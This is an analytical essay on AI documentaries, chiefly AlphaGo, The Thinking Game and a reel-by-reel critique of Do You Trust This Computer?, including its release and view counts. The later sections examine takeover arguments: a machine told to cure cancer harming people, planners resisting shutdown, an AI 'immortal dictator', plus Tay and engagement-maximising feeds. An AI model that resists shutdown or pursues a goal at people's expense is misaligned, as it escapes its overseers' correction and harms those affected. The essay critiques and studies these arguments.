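In the second game, AlphaGo plays its 37th move, a lone black stone, where no professional would have played. The commentators wonder whether Huang has made a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at one in ten thousand, according to Fan in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*.

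That figure is the policy network's estimate, learned from human games, of how likely a person would be to play the move. It doesn't measure the move's quality. The tree search looked further ahead and found that the move led to good positions, so AlphaGo played it. Hassabis later argued, also for Google Arts & Culture, that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, and that a move is creative only if it also works. Move 37 passes that test because it helped to win the game. That doesn't show whether the program had any notion of doing something new, and the film leaves open Mueller's question of whether this was creativity or only code running.

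Lee spends 12 minutes on a single move in that game, while AlphaGo takes about a minute and a half per move. He loses again, then loses the match with the third game. "I want to apologize," he tells the press, and Hassabis says he can't celebrate.

In the fourth game Lee attacks, and his 78th move lands in the middle of AlphaGo's position. Other players call it a "God move", though Lee says it was the only good move he could see. Crosbie reports that AlphaGo had given this move, too, about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played. Both estimates came from the policy network. AlphaGo could examine move 37 at length before playing it, but its search had probably spent almost no effort on replies to move 78 because the network rated that move so unlikely. AlphaGo then plays a string of odd moves that baffle its own programmers, and eventually resigns.

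Kohs told the audience at Tribeca that this was when he knew he had a film. Krieg remembers being sure on the second day. AlphaGo won the last game, taking the match 4–1.

### Grief, then consolation

Go is slow and most viewers can't read the board, so Kohs conveys the hours of play through Lee's twitches, gasps and frowns. Lee says he went from playing for himself to playing for humanity, and the commentators and crowds in Seoul add to the pressure on him. The Verge found the music crude, like a reality show's cues for when to feel nervous or relieved, but thought the feelings on screen were real.

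Some of the DeepMind team are also sad when AlphaGo wins, and admit that part of them was rooting for Lee. Nothing suggests that they were pretending. Their sadness probably helps the company's image more than any claim about its technology could have, because it is hard to resent people who look so unhappy about winning.

Then the mood lifts. Lee says that AlphaGo will "show humans things we never discovered", and that he feels thankful to have found the reason he plays Go. Near the end Fan wonders whether AI might be a tool that stretches the human mind rather than its rival. For Joshua Speiser (2018), reviewing the film for Film Threat, this reversed the usual story about machines, since the machine enlarges human creativity. The last scene presents Lee's one victory as a model for future encounters with AI, in which people should fight, refuse to give up and learn something.

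This lesson is reasonable for Go, where the professionals lost their place at the top but kept the game and gained a strong program to learn from. It applies less well to other kinds of defeat. The Verge pointed out that most people will never get such a neat confrontation, and will meet automation as star ratings they can't contest or algorithms they don't understand. A clerk who loses a job to software has no chance at a win like Lee Sedol's in the fourth game, and learns nothing from the software.

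The film's consolation also depends on what a few players said within days of the match. Lee's gratitude in 2016 may have been sincere, and the film shows the machine renewing his reason for playing. But when he retired in November 2019, aged 36, he gave AI as a reason, telling the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the number one player, there was an entity that could not be defeated.

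### What the film says about danger

Two weeks before the match, in a lecture that the University of Oxford (2016) recorded, Hassabis called DeepMind a sort of Apollo programme for AI, a comparison that also appears in the film. In private he had used a different one. *There's a Hit Movie Set Deep Inside an AI Lab*, a Wall Street Journal article (Cohen, 2026), reports that Hassabis won Kohs over nearly ten years ago by asking how he would have documented the Manhattan Project. Both projects were enormous scientific efforts with a single goal, but the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs and led to the destruction of two cities.

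The film raises the dangers of AI in one short passage between the second and third games. Video Highlight's scene-by-scene summary describes a warning against treating a simple program like a person, followed by a proposal that companies work together on the ethical use of AI. Science & Film's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* calls this a "passing mention". Kermode noticed that several participants voice fear about where such advances might lead, and was glad that nobody brings up the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine progress escapes human control.

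The cast includes Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, and Martin Rees, who has written for years about threats to the survival of civilisation. Both could have said much more about AI risk. In ten reviews of the film, including The Verge's and Film Threat's, no critic quotes either man or reports what he says. Speiser mentions "academics and philosophers" among the material that Kohs inserts between the games to vary the pace. Their appearances are probably brief, and they did not alarm the critics.

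Kohs had a better example of danger in his own footage but used it for suspense. Days before the match, the programmers knew that AlphaGo could go badly wrong, did not know how to prevent it, and went ahead. That was acceptable for a board game, where the worst outcome was embarrassment, but it would not be for a program that ran a power station. The fourth game also showed that a program can outplay nearly everyone alive and still collapse when someone does something it rated very improbable. Neither danger requires a superintelligence, and the film could have explained both in a minute. A year later, Chris Paine used Go as a warning in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, but he drew a different lesson from the same match.

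### Critics and audiences

The critics who liked *AlphaGo* liked it as a sports film. The Los Angeles Times review *Ancient Chinese board game treated with NFL-like drama and intrigue* praised it for that treatment. Crosbie pointed out that Rocky also loses in his first film. *AlphaGo* has a 100 percent approval rating and an average score of 8 out of 10 on Rotten Tomatoes, but from only ten reviews, compared with 144 for Herzog's *Lo and Behold*.

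The complaints were about the film's treatment of subjects beyond the match. Science & Film wrote that Kohs seemed to accept the idea that machines will make people better humans and made little effort to go beyond the conference rooms, although it expressed amazement that he had got into them. The Verge recommended the film for the questions it raises but warned readers not to expect answers. None of the ten reviewers asked who had paid for it. Herzog's sponsor, NETSCOUT, got more attention, perhaps because its name was unfamiliar, while everyone already knew that AlphaGo was about Google.

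*AlphaGo* opened at the Village East in New York on 29 September 2017 and in Los Angeles the following month, and had a limited run in Britain. It won best documentary at festivals in Denver, Warsaw and Traverse City. Most people probably saw it at home, on Netflix or YouTube. Its publicity can make the film's audience seem larger than it was, because the figures given by Google Arts & Culture (more than 200 million) and ROCO Films (more than 280 million) are for the live match.

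Teachers still use the film. AI4K12, an American initiative on teaching AI in schools, lists it for high school and above. Common Sense Media, which reviews films for parents, recommends it from age ten and suggests that families discuss how it contrasts popular ideas about AI with what the technology can do. Its reviewer called Lee an underdog whom "you can't help but root for". The Tribeca Film Festival brought *AlphaGo* back in 2024 in its programme of reunions and retrospectives, when it also premiered Kohs's next film about DeepMind.

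### The Thinking Game

Kohs and Krieg kept filming at DeepMind from 2018 to 2024. Kohs told Ain't It Cool News that they could go anywhere in the laboratory as long as they did not tell one research team what another was doing. One team was working on AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. When Kohs learned that a solution might be worth a Nobel Prize, he pinned a card with a sketch of a medal to the production noticeboard and code-named it "ABBA" to avoid jinxing the prize. Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, asked what the card was, but the filmmakers wouldn't tell him.

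*The Thinking Game* follows AlphaFold and Hassabis's life, from chess prodigy to head of the laboratory. In its most famous scene, he casually proposes running the program on every known protein and giving away the results. The film went on sale online in February 2025, and Google released it free on DeepMind's YouTube channel on 25 November.

Some critics have called the film an advertisement. Solis, in *Parents' Guide to The Thinking Game*, calls it a "corporate AI docu". The Express Tribune concedes that it is undeniably flattering but thinks such critics miss the point, because the film shows doubts and obsessions that outsiders rarely see. Both views can be right, since only someone the company trusted could have filmed that scene, and a filmmaker who depends on that trust has a reason not to endanger it.

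Benzinga's *Ivanka Trump Congratulates Google DeepMind CEO* (2025) reported that Hassabis had announced 200 million views after about four weeks. Cohen put the total at nearly 300 million on 16 January 2026, less than three weeks after that announcement. Chen (2026), in *The Thinking Game*, a post on a video-software company's blog, recorded 301,913,693 views and 189,405 likes on 17 February. The film therefore gained close to 100 million views in under three weeks and hardly any in the next month. It also had about one like for every 1,600 views, which is very few for a popular YouTube video. Both patterns would fit a film that Google promoted heavily for a few weeks and that many people came across as an advertisement, but the counts alone cannot confirm this.

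## Do You Trust This Computer? (2018): the film's argument, reel by reel

Chris Paine took his title from the question he saw when he plugged his phone into his laptop. He liked technology and had made two films about electric cars, but he said in the press release from Cinetic Media and Papercut Films that he realised his answer was no. He told The Pitt News, a student newspaper, in a *Q&A* that what Stephen Hawking feared from superintelligence had seemed unlikely to him at first, and that he wanted to know why Hawking was nervous.

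The film has no narrator, so its argument depends on what the speakers say and the order in which Paine and his editor, Paul Crowder, arranged their remarks. The dialogue list from The Film Collaborative divides the film into five reels.

### Reel one: Hollywood, good news and data

Paine opens with a line from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* in which the creature tells its creator that it is now the master. A quick montage then previews most of the film's topics, including unemployment, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Selmer Bringsjord, a computer scientist who does not speak again, says the machines will eventually be killing us, and Paine moves on without asking how.

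Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of *Westworld*, a television series about androids that turn on people, thinks Hollywood has "managed to inoculate the general public" against the question of machines taking over. People who have watched dozens of killer robots on screen may dismiss the idea when scientists raise it. Nolan admits he feels a little silly talking about it himself.

He gives no evidence, and the same films could just as easily have made people more afraid. His claim is also hard to argue with, because it blames Hollywood for viewers' doubts before they have heard the argument. Paine uses such films himself. He has just shown a robot crushing a skull in *Terminator 2*, and clips from *2001*, *WarGames*, *Forbidden Planet*, *Ex Machina*, *The Matrix* and *RoboCop* follow.

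The next few minutes cover AI's potential benefits. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research says he has lost his mother, his brother, his sister-in-law and their children to car accidents. He says automation could almost eliminate such deaths, which he puts at 30,000 a year in America and about a million worldwide. Brian Herman, a doctor, shows a program that compares one patient's mammogram with a million others. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to stop ageing. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, asks how a smarter machine could fail to be better, then says he came to find this view a bit naive.

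Paine spends the rest of the reel on data. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, says that online shops use machine learning to work out that a certain customer will pay two cents more. He says that companies hold such extensive files on people that they may know more about you than your mother does, and that the law hardly limits how companies use those files. Michal Kosinski, a Stanford psychologist, says that if you printed one day of humanity's data on double-sided paper, the stack would reach the sun four times over. But at his own figure of 500 megabytes per person, the stack for seven billion people would reach less than halfway, assuming a sheet holds about 6,000 characters and is a tenth of a millimetre thick.

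James Barrat, a documentary maker, then calls Google's work the Manhattan Project of AI, the comparison Demis Hassabis had used in private to recruit Greg Kohs. Scott Phoenix, who ran an AI company, plays this down a little, saying that Google's algorithms date largely from the 1980s and that a program trained on handwritten digits learns only what distinguishes a 1 from a 2.

### Reel two: Watson, cats and the surgeon who forgot

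IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, after processing 200 million pages of text. David Ferrucci, who led the project, is careful about what it did, saying that most language programs look at which words appear near each other and do not build a logical model of the world. Yet a few minutes later he predicts that within three to five years a computer will learn "how to build understanding", much as the human mind does.

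In this reel, Andrew Ng describes an experiment from the early days of Google Brain. His team connected a thousand computers into one large neural network and trained it on YouTube videos for a week. The researchers then looked inside and found a "neuron", a single unit in the network, that responded strongly to human faces. They found another that responded to cats, even though the training data had no labels identifying cats.

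Tim Urban, a popular technology writer, has just explained learning as a baby's brain strengthening whatever earns a reward. This is a fair sketch of how a program learns a video game from its score, but the cat network had no rewards. It learned by compressing images and trying to rebuild them, which works best if some units specialise in common patterns, and cats were common on YouTube. Elon Musk says that a neural network is very close to a simulation of the brain. Together, the two explanations make the experiment seem more like an infant becoming aware than it was.

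Paine then turns to jobs. Barrat introduces Baxter, a factory robot that costs about as much as a minimum-wage worker earns in a year. He says it will replace three such workers because it never rests. He expects America's four million professional drivers and seven million data-entry workers to be unemployed soon. Ng says new radiologists could find it hard to spend a 40-year career only reading scans. Nolan adds that work gives people an identity as well as money, and that societies that lose it tend to turn violent.

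The most persuasive evidence in this reel comes from Enrique Jacome, a surgeon who does about 150 hysterectomies a year, nearly all of them with a robot. He opens the patient up in only about one a year, which makes him uncomfortable because he no longer remembers how to do it. His worry comes from his own experience rather than a forecast, but it has little to do with AI. The robot is a very good tool that he controls himself, and Shivon Zilis, whom Paine's press kit calls a director of OpenAI, says that surgical robots often have little intelligence.

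### Reel three: smiles and autonomous weapons

Reel two ends with Nolan saying that machines will manipulate people easily, since he can make you like him just by smiling at you a lot. Reel three begins at Affectiva, a company whose software reads emotions from faces, where Rana el Kaliouby has children smile at a tablet. She talks about health and meditation apps and never mentions manipulation, but after Nolan's remark the children's smiles look like data for training a machine to manipulate people. Paine told The Pitt News that he gave her a lot of credit for appearing, because women in the field do not want to be seen as troublemakers.

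In Osaka, Hiroshi Ishiguro introduces Erica, an android that can follow a visitor with her gaze and says she likes Shiba Inu dogs. His team has given her a simple desire, to be well recognised. Ishiguro thinks a robot with its own desires could understand people's desires, and wonders whether people and robots might come to love each other. The film then turns to Nolan, speaking separately, who asks what happens when such a creature learns to adjust its own loyalty and cunning.

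Russell then says that autonomous weapons keep him awake "right now". An army that flies drones remotely needs pilots, so the number of drones it can use at once depends on how many people it can train and persuade. If software chooses the targets, that limit disappears, and one person can launch as many drones as they can afford. For this reason, Russell calls autonomous weapons weapons of mass destruction. He thinks a person on a battlefield full of them would survive for seconds.

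Peter Singer, a specialist in military technology (not the philosopher), uses the history of submarine warfare to answer the hope that decent countries will refuse to use autonomous weapons. Britain and the United States found submarine attacks horrifying in the First World War, and America entered that war partly because of them. Yet five hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American commanders ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. This is only one historical comparison, but it is a good one because it shows how quickly a government can drop a rule it sincerely believed in. Sean Gourley, the founder of a data-analysis company, asks what the Pentagon will do about its promise not to build fully autonomous attackers once China and Russia deploy them.

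Paine ends the reel with the open letter of July 2015. News anchors correctly describe it as a call to ban autonomous weapons, but Max Tegmark then says the letter asks researchers to aim for "beneficial intelligence" instead of "pure undirected intelligence". Hawking used nearly the same words that October when discussing human-level AI and beyond, in an online question session that Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Tegmark's description fits the open letter of January 2015, which did not ask for a ban. He was probably describing that letter, and the edit attached his words to the July one. When Russell then says that 6,000 people signed, viewers may well think all of them were worried about superintelligence.

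### Reel four: a dinner and a string of games

The fourth reel starts at night in San Francisco, at a private dinner of the Future of Life Institute. John Markoff, who covered Silicon Valley for the New York Times, remarks that the guests are secretive and that it is interesting to see them together. Russell tells them that humans owe everything they have to intelligence, not to big teeth or claws, and that AI's current path "heads off a cliff".

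Musk says that DeepMind wants to create a digital superintelligence smarter than all humans combined. Russell describes DeepMind's program that learned 40 Atari games using only the screen image and the score. He says that if a newborn baby did that by the afternoon, you would think it was possessed. Markoff then discusses Go, and Urban discusses poker, where a program began decisively beating the best players after seven days. Urban concludes that AI may be slow to master a new skill but is unstoppable once it has.

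Kohs spent much of *AlphaGo* on Lee Sedol's victory in the fourth game, when the program's play collapsed in front of its makers. Nobody in Paine's film mentions that game or names Lee. Urban also talks about one AI that picks up skill after skill, but the poker program came from Carnegie Mellon, and neither it nor AlphaGo could play the other's game. The argument about superintelligence requires a single machine that is becoming good at everything. Separate programs, each good at one game, show only that engineers are getting better at building game-playing programs.

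Musk makes a similar leap, from access to ability, when he says that DeepMind's AI has administrator-level access to Google's servers to save energy, and that "a little software update" could let it take over the whole company's system. Someone would have to write that update, and a program that adjusts cooling would need information about Google's other systems to take them over.

### The superintelligence argument, step by step

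After these games, the speakers put the argument together in less than ten minutes. Barrat says that researchers will not reach human-level intelligence and then stop. This is plausible because a company that had just built a machine as capable as its own engineers would have strong commercial reasons to improve it. Barrat assumes that machines will get that far, and that "smarter than us" means something definite. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, rejects the second assumption, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and nobody can rank all minds on one scale. Russell answered him in an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He wrote that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but survive only because people allow it.

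Tegmark calls superhuman AI the last invention people will ever have to make, and says they must be open to the possibility of losing control of it. A promotional synopsis for the film asks whether AI will "prove to be our final invention", which is almost the title of Barrat's book on the subject (Penguin Random House, *James Barrat*).

Russell explains why control matters. Suppose you ask a machine to cure cancer, he says, and then discover that its method conflicts with many other things you care about. He gives no example of such a method, but a machine told only to find a cure as fast as possible might give tumours to healthy people so that it had more patients to study. So a good goal is not enough, because "cure cancer" leaves out nearly everything a decent doctor takes for granted. This scenario assumes that the machine pursues one fixed objective and can act on a large scale before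 anyone intervenes.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replies in the same article that the machine may understand the trouble perfectly well, but has no reason to count it as harm if the objective leaves it out. A self-driving car, likewise, would not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it got better at driving. This seems right for a machine with a fixed goal, but engineers may stop building machines that way, and Russell hopes they will.

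The edit leaves out a step the argument needs, which is why the researchers don't turn off the cancer machine when they discover that it is giving people tumours. Russell explains in his slides for one of his talks that any sufficiently capable planner has an incentive to avoid shutdown, whatever its goal. No one in Paine's film explains this. Gourley comes closest in reel five, when he says that it would be hard to unplug a system distributed across the planet and then, with no explanation, across the solar system.

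Musk moves directly from the cancer machine to the end of humanity. He says an AI whose goal put people in its way would destroy them "as a matter of course", much as road builders flatten an anthill on their route without hating the ants. Hawking had made the same comparison in 2015, with a hydroelectric project instead of a road, and said the real risk was "competence", not malice. The comparison shows clearly that a machine need not be evil to be deadly. But it assumes what the argument was supposed to prove, that the machine will be as far above people as people are above ants and will have a goal that people stand in the way of.

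Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks the ant comparison fails in another respect. She argues that people get nothing from ants mainly because we can't talk to them. If we could, ants might clean pipes or keep pests off crops in return for a little sugar, and most of those in a road's path would be worth moving because the builder could simply tell them to move. AI systems can communicate with us, so they might find it easier to bargain with us than to destroy us. Grace concedes that machines may one day do everything people can, which would leave us with little to offer. Her objection therefore weakens Musk's claim that AI would destroy us "as a matter of course", but it doesn't remove the danger. In England, the law requires road builders to move protected newts before they start work, and Russell wants protecting humans to be part of a machine's job in roughly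 the same way.

The next passage is about timing. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Leo Szilard read this the next morning, was annoyed, and, in Russell's telling, worked out a nuclear chain reaction a few months later. Russell's slides date the invention to that same day. Szilard didn't demonstrate the reaction in uranium that would make it practical until 1939. The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is impossible, and that a breakthrough may come without warning. But experts have also rightly doubted many inventions that are now forgotten, so one famous mistake is weak evidence of how often they are wrong. Russell adds that three or four breakthroughs of that size might be enough for superintelligence, but doesn't explain where the number comes from.

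Tegmark makes the strongest argument in the film because it doesn't depend on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. If it will take 20 years to learn how to keep AI beneficial, he says, people should start today, and not when "some dudes drinking Red Bull" are about to turn the machine on. If superintelligence is 50 years away and the safety work takes 20, people can wait 30 years to begin, but if it is 25 years away they can wait only five. Nobody knows how far away superintelligence is or how long the work will take. Starting too early would waste some researchers' time, but starting too late could be catastrophic. Russell's article makes the same point with an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, since nobody would wait until 2068 to prepare.

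Tegmark assumes that safety research done now will be useful later, although nobody knows how a superintelligent machine would be designed. That is harder to predict than an asteroid's path, so a sceptic could reply that research done decades ahead might solve the wrong problem.

Then Musk says, "We have five years," without saying until what, and adds that superintelligence will arrive in his lifetime, "one hundred percent". Coming after Tegmark, the five-year figure is damaging, because if safety takes 20 years and people have five, they are already 15 years late and the sensible plan has failed. Hawking, to whom Paine dedicated the film, had told his questioners in 2015 not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure whether superintelligence would arrive in their lifetime.

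### The doctor who wanted to be a machine

Paine now asks people in the street whether they trust their computers. One says yes, very much, and another suspects hers is on even when it is off. He then returns to Herman, who is about to treat a patient's aneurysm, a weak, bulging blood vessel in the brain, by filling it with a tiny metal coil. The patient says she isn't too worried, partly because she has confidence in Herman.

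The coil barely holds. Herman puts the risk of a very bad outcome at perhaps 20 percent and agonises for ten minutes over what to do. He says afterwards that he let his relationship with the patient influence him when he should have considered only the safest route. He says a computer feels nothing and does what it's supposed to do, and adds, "I want to be AI in this case."

It is the most interesting scene in the film, because the patient trusts Herman for the same reason that Herman distrusts himself. But Herman assumes that the computer would do what it's supposed to do, which Russell has questioned for the previous ten minutes. A few minutes later, at the start of reel five, Kaplan calls machines "natural psychopaths", meaning that they lack feeling, as Herman wished he did.

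Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, appears between the two. He once built a robot that taught itself to walk, and when his team cut off one of its legs, it learned to limp in about a day. Horvitz follows with a comparison to the Wright brothers, whose canvas plane flew at Kitty Hawk in 1903, about 65 years before the first jumbo jets. He says that AI is at its Kitty Hawk now and that in another 65 summers machines will be beyond human control. On whether we should worry, he says, "I'm not sure it's going to help." In 2015 he had been a prominent optimist. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* quotes him as saying that he fundamentally didn't think people would lose control of AI. He may have changed his mind, or Paine may have cut whatever he said next.

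### Reel five: AI that isn't very clever

In the first half of reel five, which does not cover superintelligence, Kaplan describes the flash crash of May 2010, when the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes. By then computers were starting more than 60 percent of trades. Justin Wisz, another interviewee, explains the crash by saying that "algorithms responded to algorithms". If one program sells whenever prices fall by 1 percent, its sales may push them down by another 1 percent, which triggers the next program, and so on. None of the programs has to be clever or faulty for this to happen. Nolan says that no regulator can adapt fast enough to prevent it.

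Swiss journalist Hannes Grassegger describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from messages people sent it on Twitter. Trolls sent it abuse, and within 24 hours Tay was tweeting racist remarks and Microsoft withdrew it. Paine then turns to Facebook. Kosinski explains that the program behind its news feed has one task, to keep users engaged, and that it achieved this without understanding that some of what engaged them was false. He says nearly two billion people spend close to an hour a day with it.

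This is a misspecified objective, and in the 2019 article Russell uses social-media algorithms as a present example of the fault he fears in superintelligence. If Paine had put Kosinski's account of Facebook next to Russell's cancer machine, viewers could have seen the same mistake at two scales, and also the difference between the two cases. Kosinski says Facebook's engineers want to get rid of fake news and find it hard, but they can still turn their program off.

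The last present-day harm the film covers is election manipulation. Paine uses clips of Alexander Nix, the head of the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, boasting that it holds 4,000 or 5,000 facts about every American adult and that it helped Senator Ted Cruz rise from under 5 percent to above 35 percent in the Republican race. Grassegger explains that campaigns can now send a false story to a chosen person, watch the reaction and adjust the next one. Nolan hedges the evidence with "according to its own hype", "allegedly" and "if we believe the hype", but then calls Brexit and Donald Trump's election epochal events connected to a piece of software. That conclusion is much too strong for evidence he has hedged so heavily. Urban calls 2016 the perfect example of AI producing fake news for a purpose, without hedging at all.

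Nolan departs from the reel-four argument just before the Facebook passage. He says over footage of dictators that people worry about AI as a "master chess player" that will outmanoeuvre them, but it "won't have to actually be that smart" to disrupt civilisation, because the last century showed that it doesn't take a genius to change the course of history for the worse.

Nolan's claim assumes far less than Musk's. It doesn't require breakthroughs or machines that match people in anything, and it doesn't require loss of control, since the people who buy political advertising know what they are doing. It does require evidence that crude AI has changed large events, and his main example is a company whose sales talk he tells viewers to distrust. His view also changes the remedy, because stopping a superintelligence is a research problem, while a parliament could regulate political advertising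 next year.

Nolan departs from this position near the end, when he says that people have opened Pandora's box and are creating "a new life form on Earth". Paine seems to have liked both ideas. In his *Director's Statement* on the film's website, he quotes Nolan's line about AI not having to be smart and says it "rings truer than ever", but then names the threat from autonomous weapons as the film's biggest concern. The statement does not mention superintelligence by name, though it had brought him to the subject.

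### How the time divides, and what the order does

The film's dialogue list contains about 8,400 spoken words. By a rough count, 40 percent of them concern present harms, including autonomous weapons. Superintelligence takes up a quarter if that includes Google's ambitions, DeepMind's games, Kitty Hawk and merging with machines, and about 14 percent, or some 1,200 words, if it doesn't. Another 23 percent cover benefits and explanations of the technology, and the remaining 12 percent cover trust, consciousness and the street interviews. The boundaries are debatable, but no reasonable way of drawing them would put superintelligence ahead of present harms.

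Nolan, a television writer, speaks most, with about 950 words, followed by Russell with 730, Gourley with 570 and Musk with 530. Russell's words would take him about five minutes to say.

Paine gives superintelligence more prominence than its share of the film suggests. Three fifths of that material comes in reel four, after viewers have watched a doctor compare mammograms, heard Ng's cat story and seen Jacome admit what he has forgotten. These are mostly things that the speakers did or saw themselves. A viewer who has found the speakers reliable for 45 minutes has reason to believe them about the future too, though having built a neural network in 2012 is little help in predicting when a machine that nobody knows how to build will arrive. The order can also make the later claims look like a continuation of the earlier ones. Messenger Mountain News, a local paper, described the film as a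 progression from AI to "the new AI" to "Super AI". The Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* (2018) saw less of a progression and complained that the film jumps from subject to subject.

Paine kept the half of Ng's view that fits the film. Ng appears only in reel two, with the cats and the radiologists. In 2017 he told an audience at Stanford that the real concern was lost jobs, and that talk of evil AI was whitewashing it, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). He also repeated his joke about overpopulation on Mars. Russell's reply to the joke was that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. Years later Ng was still calling fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped", in a *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* for a forum at the US Senate. It isn't known whether he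 voiced these doubts on camera, but no one in the finished film disputes that superintelligence is a serious danger.

### Musk's two remedies

Paine leaves solutions until the last few minutes, and most of them come from Musk. "If you can't beat them, join them," Musk says, and he thinks people will have to merge with AI or be left behind. Nolan and Zilis explain the practical difficulty, which is that people take in a great deal through their eyes but send information out slowly, through their voices and thumbs. A faster connection between brain and computer would let people keep up. No one mentions that Musk had co-founded Neuralink, a brain implant company, in 2016.

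He says that he could be wrong and is open to better ideas. But a faster connection would not correct a misspecified objective, and a person joined to a machine that does nearly all the thinking might be able to make requests but not control the result.

Musk's other remedy is to "democratise" AI. If one company or small group develops "god-like" superintelligence, he says, it could take over the world. A human tyrant eventually dies, he argues, but an AI would live forever as "an immortal dictator from which we could never escape". These are the last words anyone speaks in the film.

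It is not clear who the dictator is. Musk starts with people who build a superintelligence and use it to rule, but by the end of the passage the ruler is the AI. In the Fortune article *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, Ducharme (2018) understood the dictator to be whoever develops the machine. GeekWire, which called the line the film's "money quote", took the dictator to be an evil computer, and Inverse connected the line with the anthill. If the machine obeys its owners perfectly, the danger comes from them, but if it obeys nobody, it hardly matters whether a small or a large group built it.

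Democratising AI makes sense as a defence against the owners, because rivals with equally powerful machines could hold a would-be tyrant in check. OpenAI, which Musk had co-chaired, grew partly out of this hope. But democratising AI could increase the danger from machines that nobody controls. Suppose each superintelligence has an independent 5 percent chance of having a disastrously misspecified objective. With 20 machines, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The safe machines might stop the faulty ones, but Musk would need to explain why they could. His remedy also conflicts with Russell's warning in reel three that a single person with a little program could commit mass murder, since democratised superintelligence would give every such person a far more capable program.

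The two remedies also conflict. The first people to merge with a superintelligence would be the small, god-like group that Musk fears, so merging is safe only if everybody can do it at about the same time. Paine uses "democratise" in a milder sense. He told The Pitt News that he wanted everyone to have a say in where the technology is headed, and that "five guys at Google, two guys at Facebook, the NSA and China" should not be in charge. That calls for voters and laws, but doesn't require giving everyone a superintelligence.

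Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley had been publishing on a remedy since 2016. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) proposes that engineers stop giving machines fixed objectives and build them to be uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before acting and to let people turn it off, because their wanting to do so would be evidence that it had misunderstood them. The proposal has difficulties, but it directly addresses the cancer example, and Paine left it out. He closes the film with a card stating that AI is a multi-billion dollar industry "with almost no regulations". The only regulation anyone in the film proposes is a ban on autonomous weapons.

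## Do You Trust This Computer? on release: Musk's free weekend and the critics

Chris Paine first showed *Do You Trust This Computer?* to the public in Los Angeles on the evening of Thursday, 5 April 2018. Within hours anyone could watch it online for free, because Elon Musk, one of its main speakers, had offered to pay. News stories that weekend were mostly about Musk. Most reviews came in August, when the film opened in New York.

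### The free weekend

Right after the premiere, Cinetic Media and Papercut Films announced in a statement, which BroadwayWorld reprinted, that Musk would pay for the film to stream free on its website from "Thursday midnight through Saturday midnight". It would also be showing at the Laemmle Monica, and people could rent or buy it on the website afterwards. Musk said he was paying because it was important for a lot of people to see it.

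The producers promised 48 hours of free viewing, but Musk promised about 72 in his tweet. He wrote, "Nothing will affect the future of humanity more than digital super-intelligence," and told his followers they could watch for free until Sunday night. GeekWire and the Live Science article *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* also gave Sunday as the last day, but they may have taken it from the tweet.

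At 3:06 on Sunday morning, a reader commented under Slashdot's *Elon Musk Is Paying For Free Streaming of a New Documentary* (2018) that the stream had frozen nine minutes in. If Slashdot's clock ran on Eastern time, it was six minutes past midnight in Los Angeles, and the producers might have just switched the film off. A slow connection could also explain the freeze.

Accounts of when Musk tweeted differ too. Ducharme puts the tweet early on Friday and Big Think puts it on Thursday evening, and both would be right if he posted late on Thursday evening in California. He also tweeted "You are my creator, but I am your master", crediting Mary Shelley. Ducharme found the comparison with Frankenstein's monster unclear, although Paine opens the film with the same quotation.

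### Five million views

Slashdot reported that Musk tweeted on Saturday that the film had received 5 million views in 36 hours. The timing fits if the film went online at midnight on Thursday, since 36 hours later was noon on Saturday.

Musk's claimed view count is harder to judge. It works out to about 139,000 views an hour. If every viewer had watched all 78 minutes, an average of about 180,000 people would have been watching at any moment, day and night. Brown noted in *Elon Musk Urges People to Watch Chris Paine's A.I. Movie* that Musk had 21 million Twitter followers at the time, so he was claiming nearly one view for every four followers, though news stories also sent people to the site.

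Musk didn't say what he meant by a view. A website can count one when somebody opens the page, or only after they have watched for a certain time, and it may count the same person again if they reload a frozen stream. On the forum of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, one student said they started the film that weekend but didn't finish it before the offer closed. That student and the Slashdot reader who watched nine minutes were probably both counted as views.

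Slashdot attributed the figure to Musk, and no independent count seems to exist. By June 2024 only about 1,700 people had rated the film on IMDb, roughly one for every 3,000 claimed views, but this is weak evidence against the figure because few people rate what they watch. Sites can also count views loosely. When Musk interviewed Donald Trump in 2024 on X (formerly Twitter), the site counted everyone who glanced at the post, some of them more than once, according to TheWrap's *Trump's Elon Musk Interview Gets More Than 95 Million Views*. Paine's website may have counted more strictly.

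Even if only one viewer in ten reached the end, that would be 500,000 people, a large audience for a documentary and about seven times as many as bought American cinema tickets for *Lo and Behold*.

### Later life

The film ran at Cinema Village in New York from 17 to 23 August. Rotten Tomatoes gives 3 January 2019 as the streaming date, although paid video on demand had begun the previous August. The film later appeared on YouTube, and Apple TV still listed it in July 2026.

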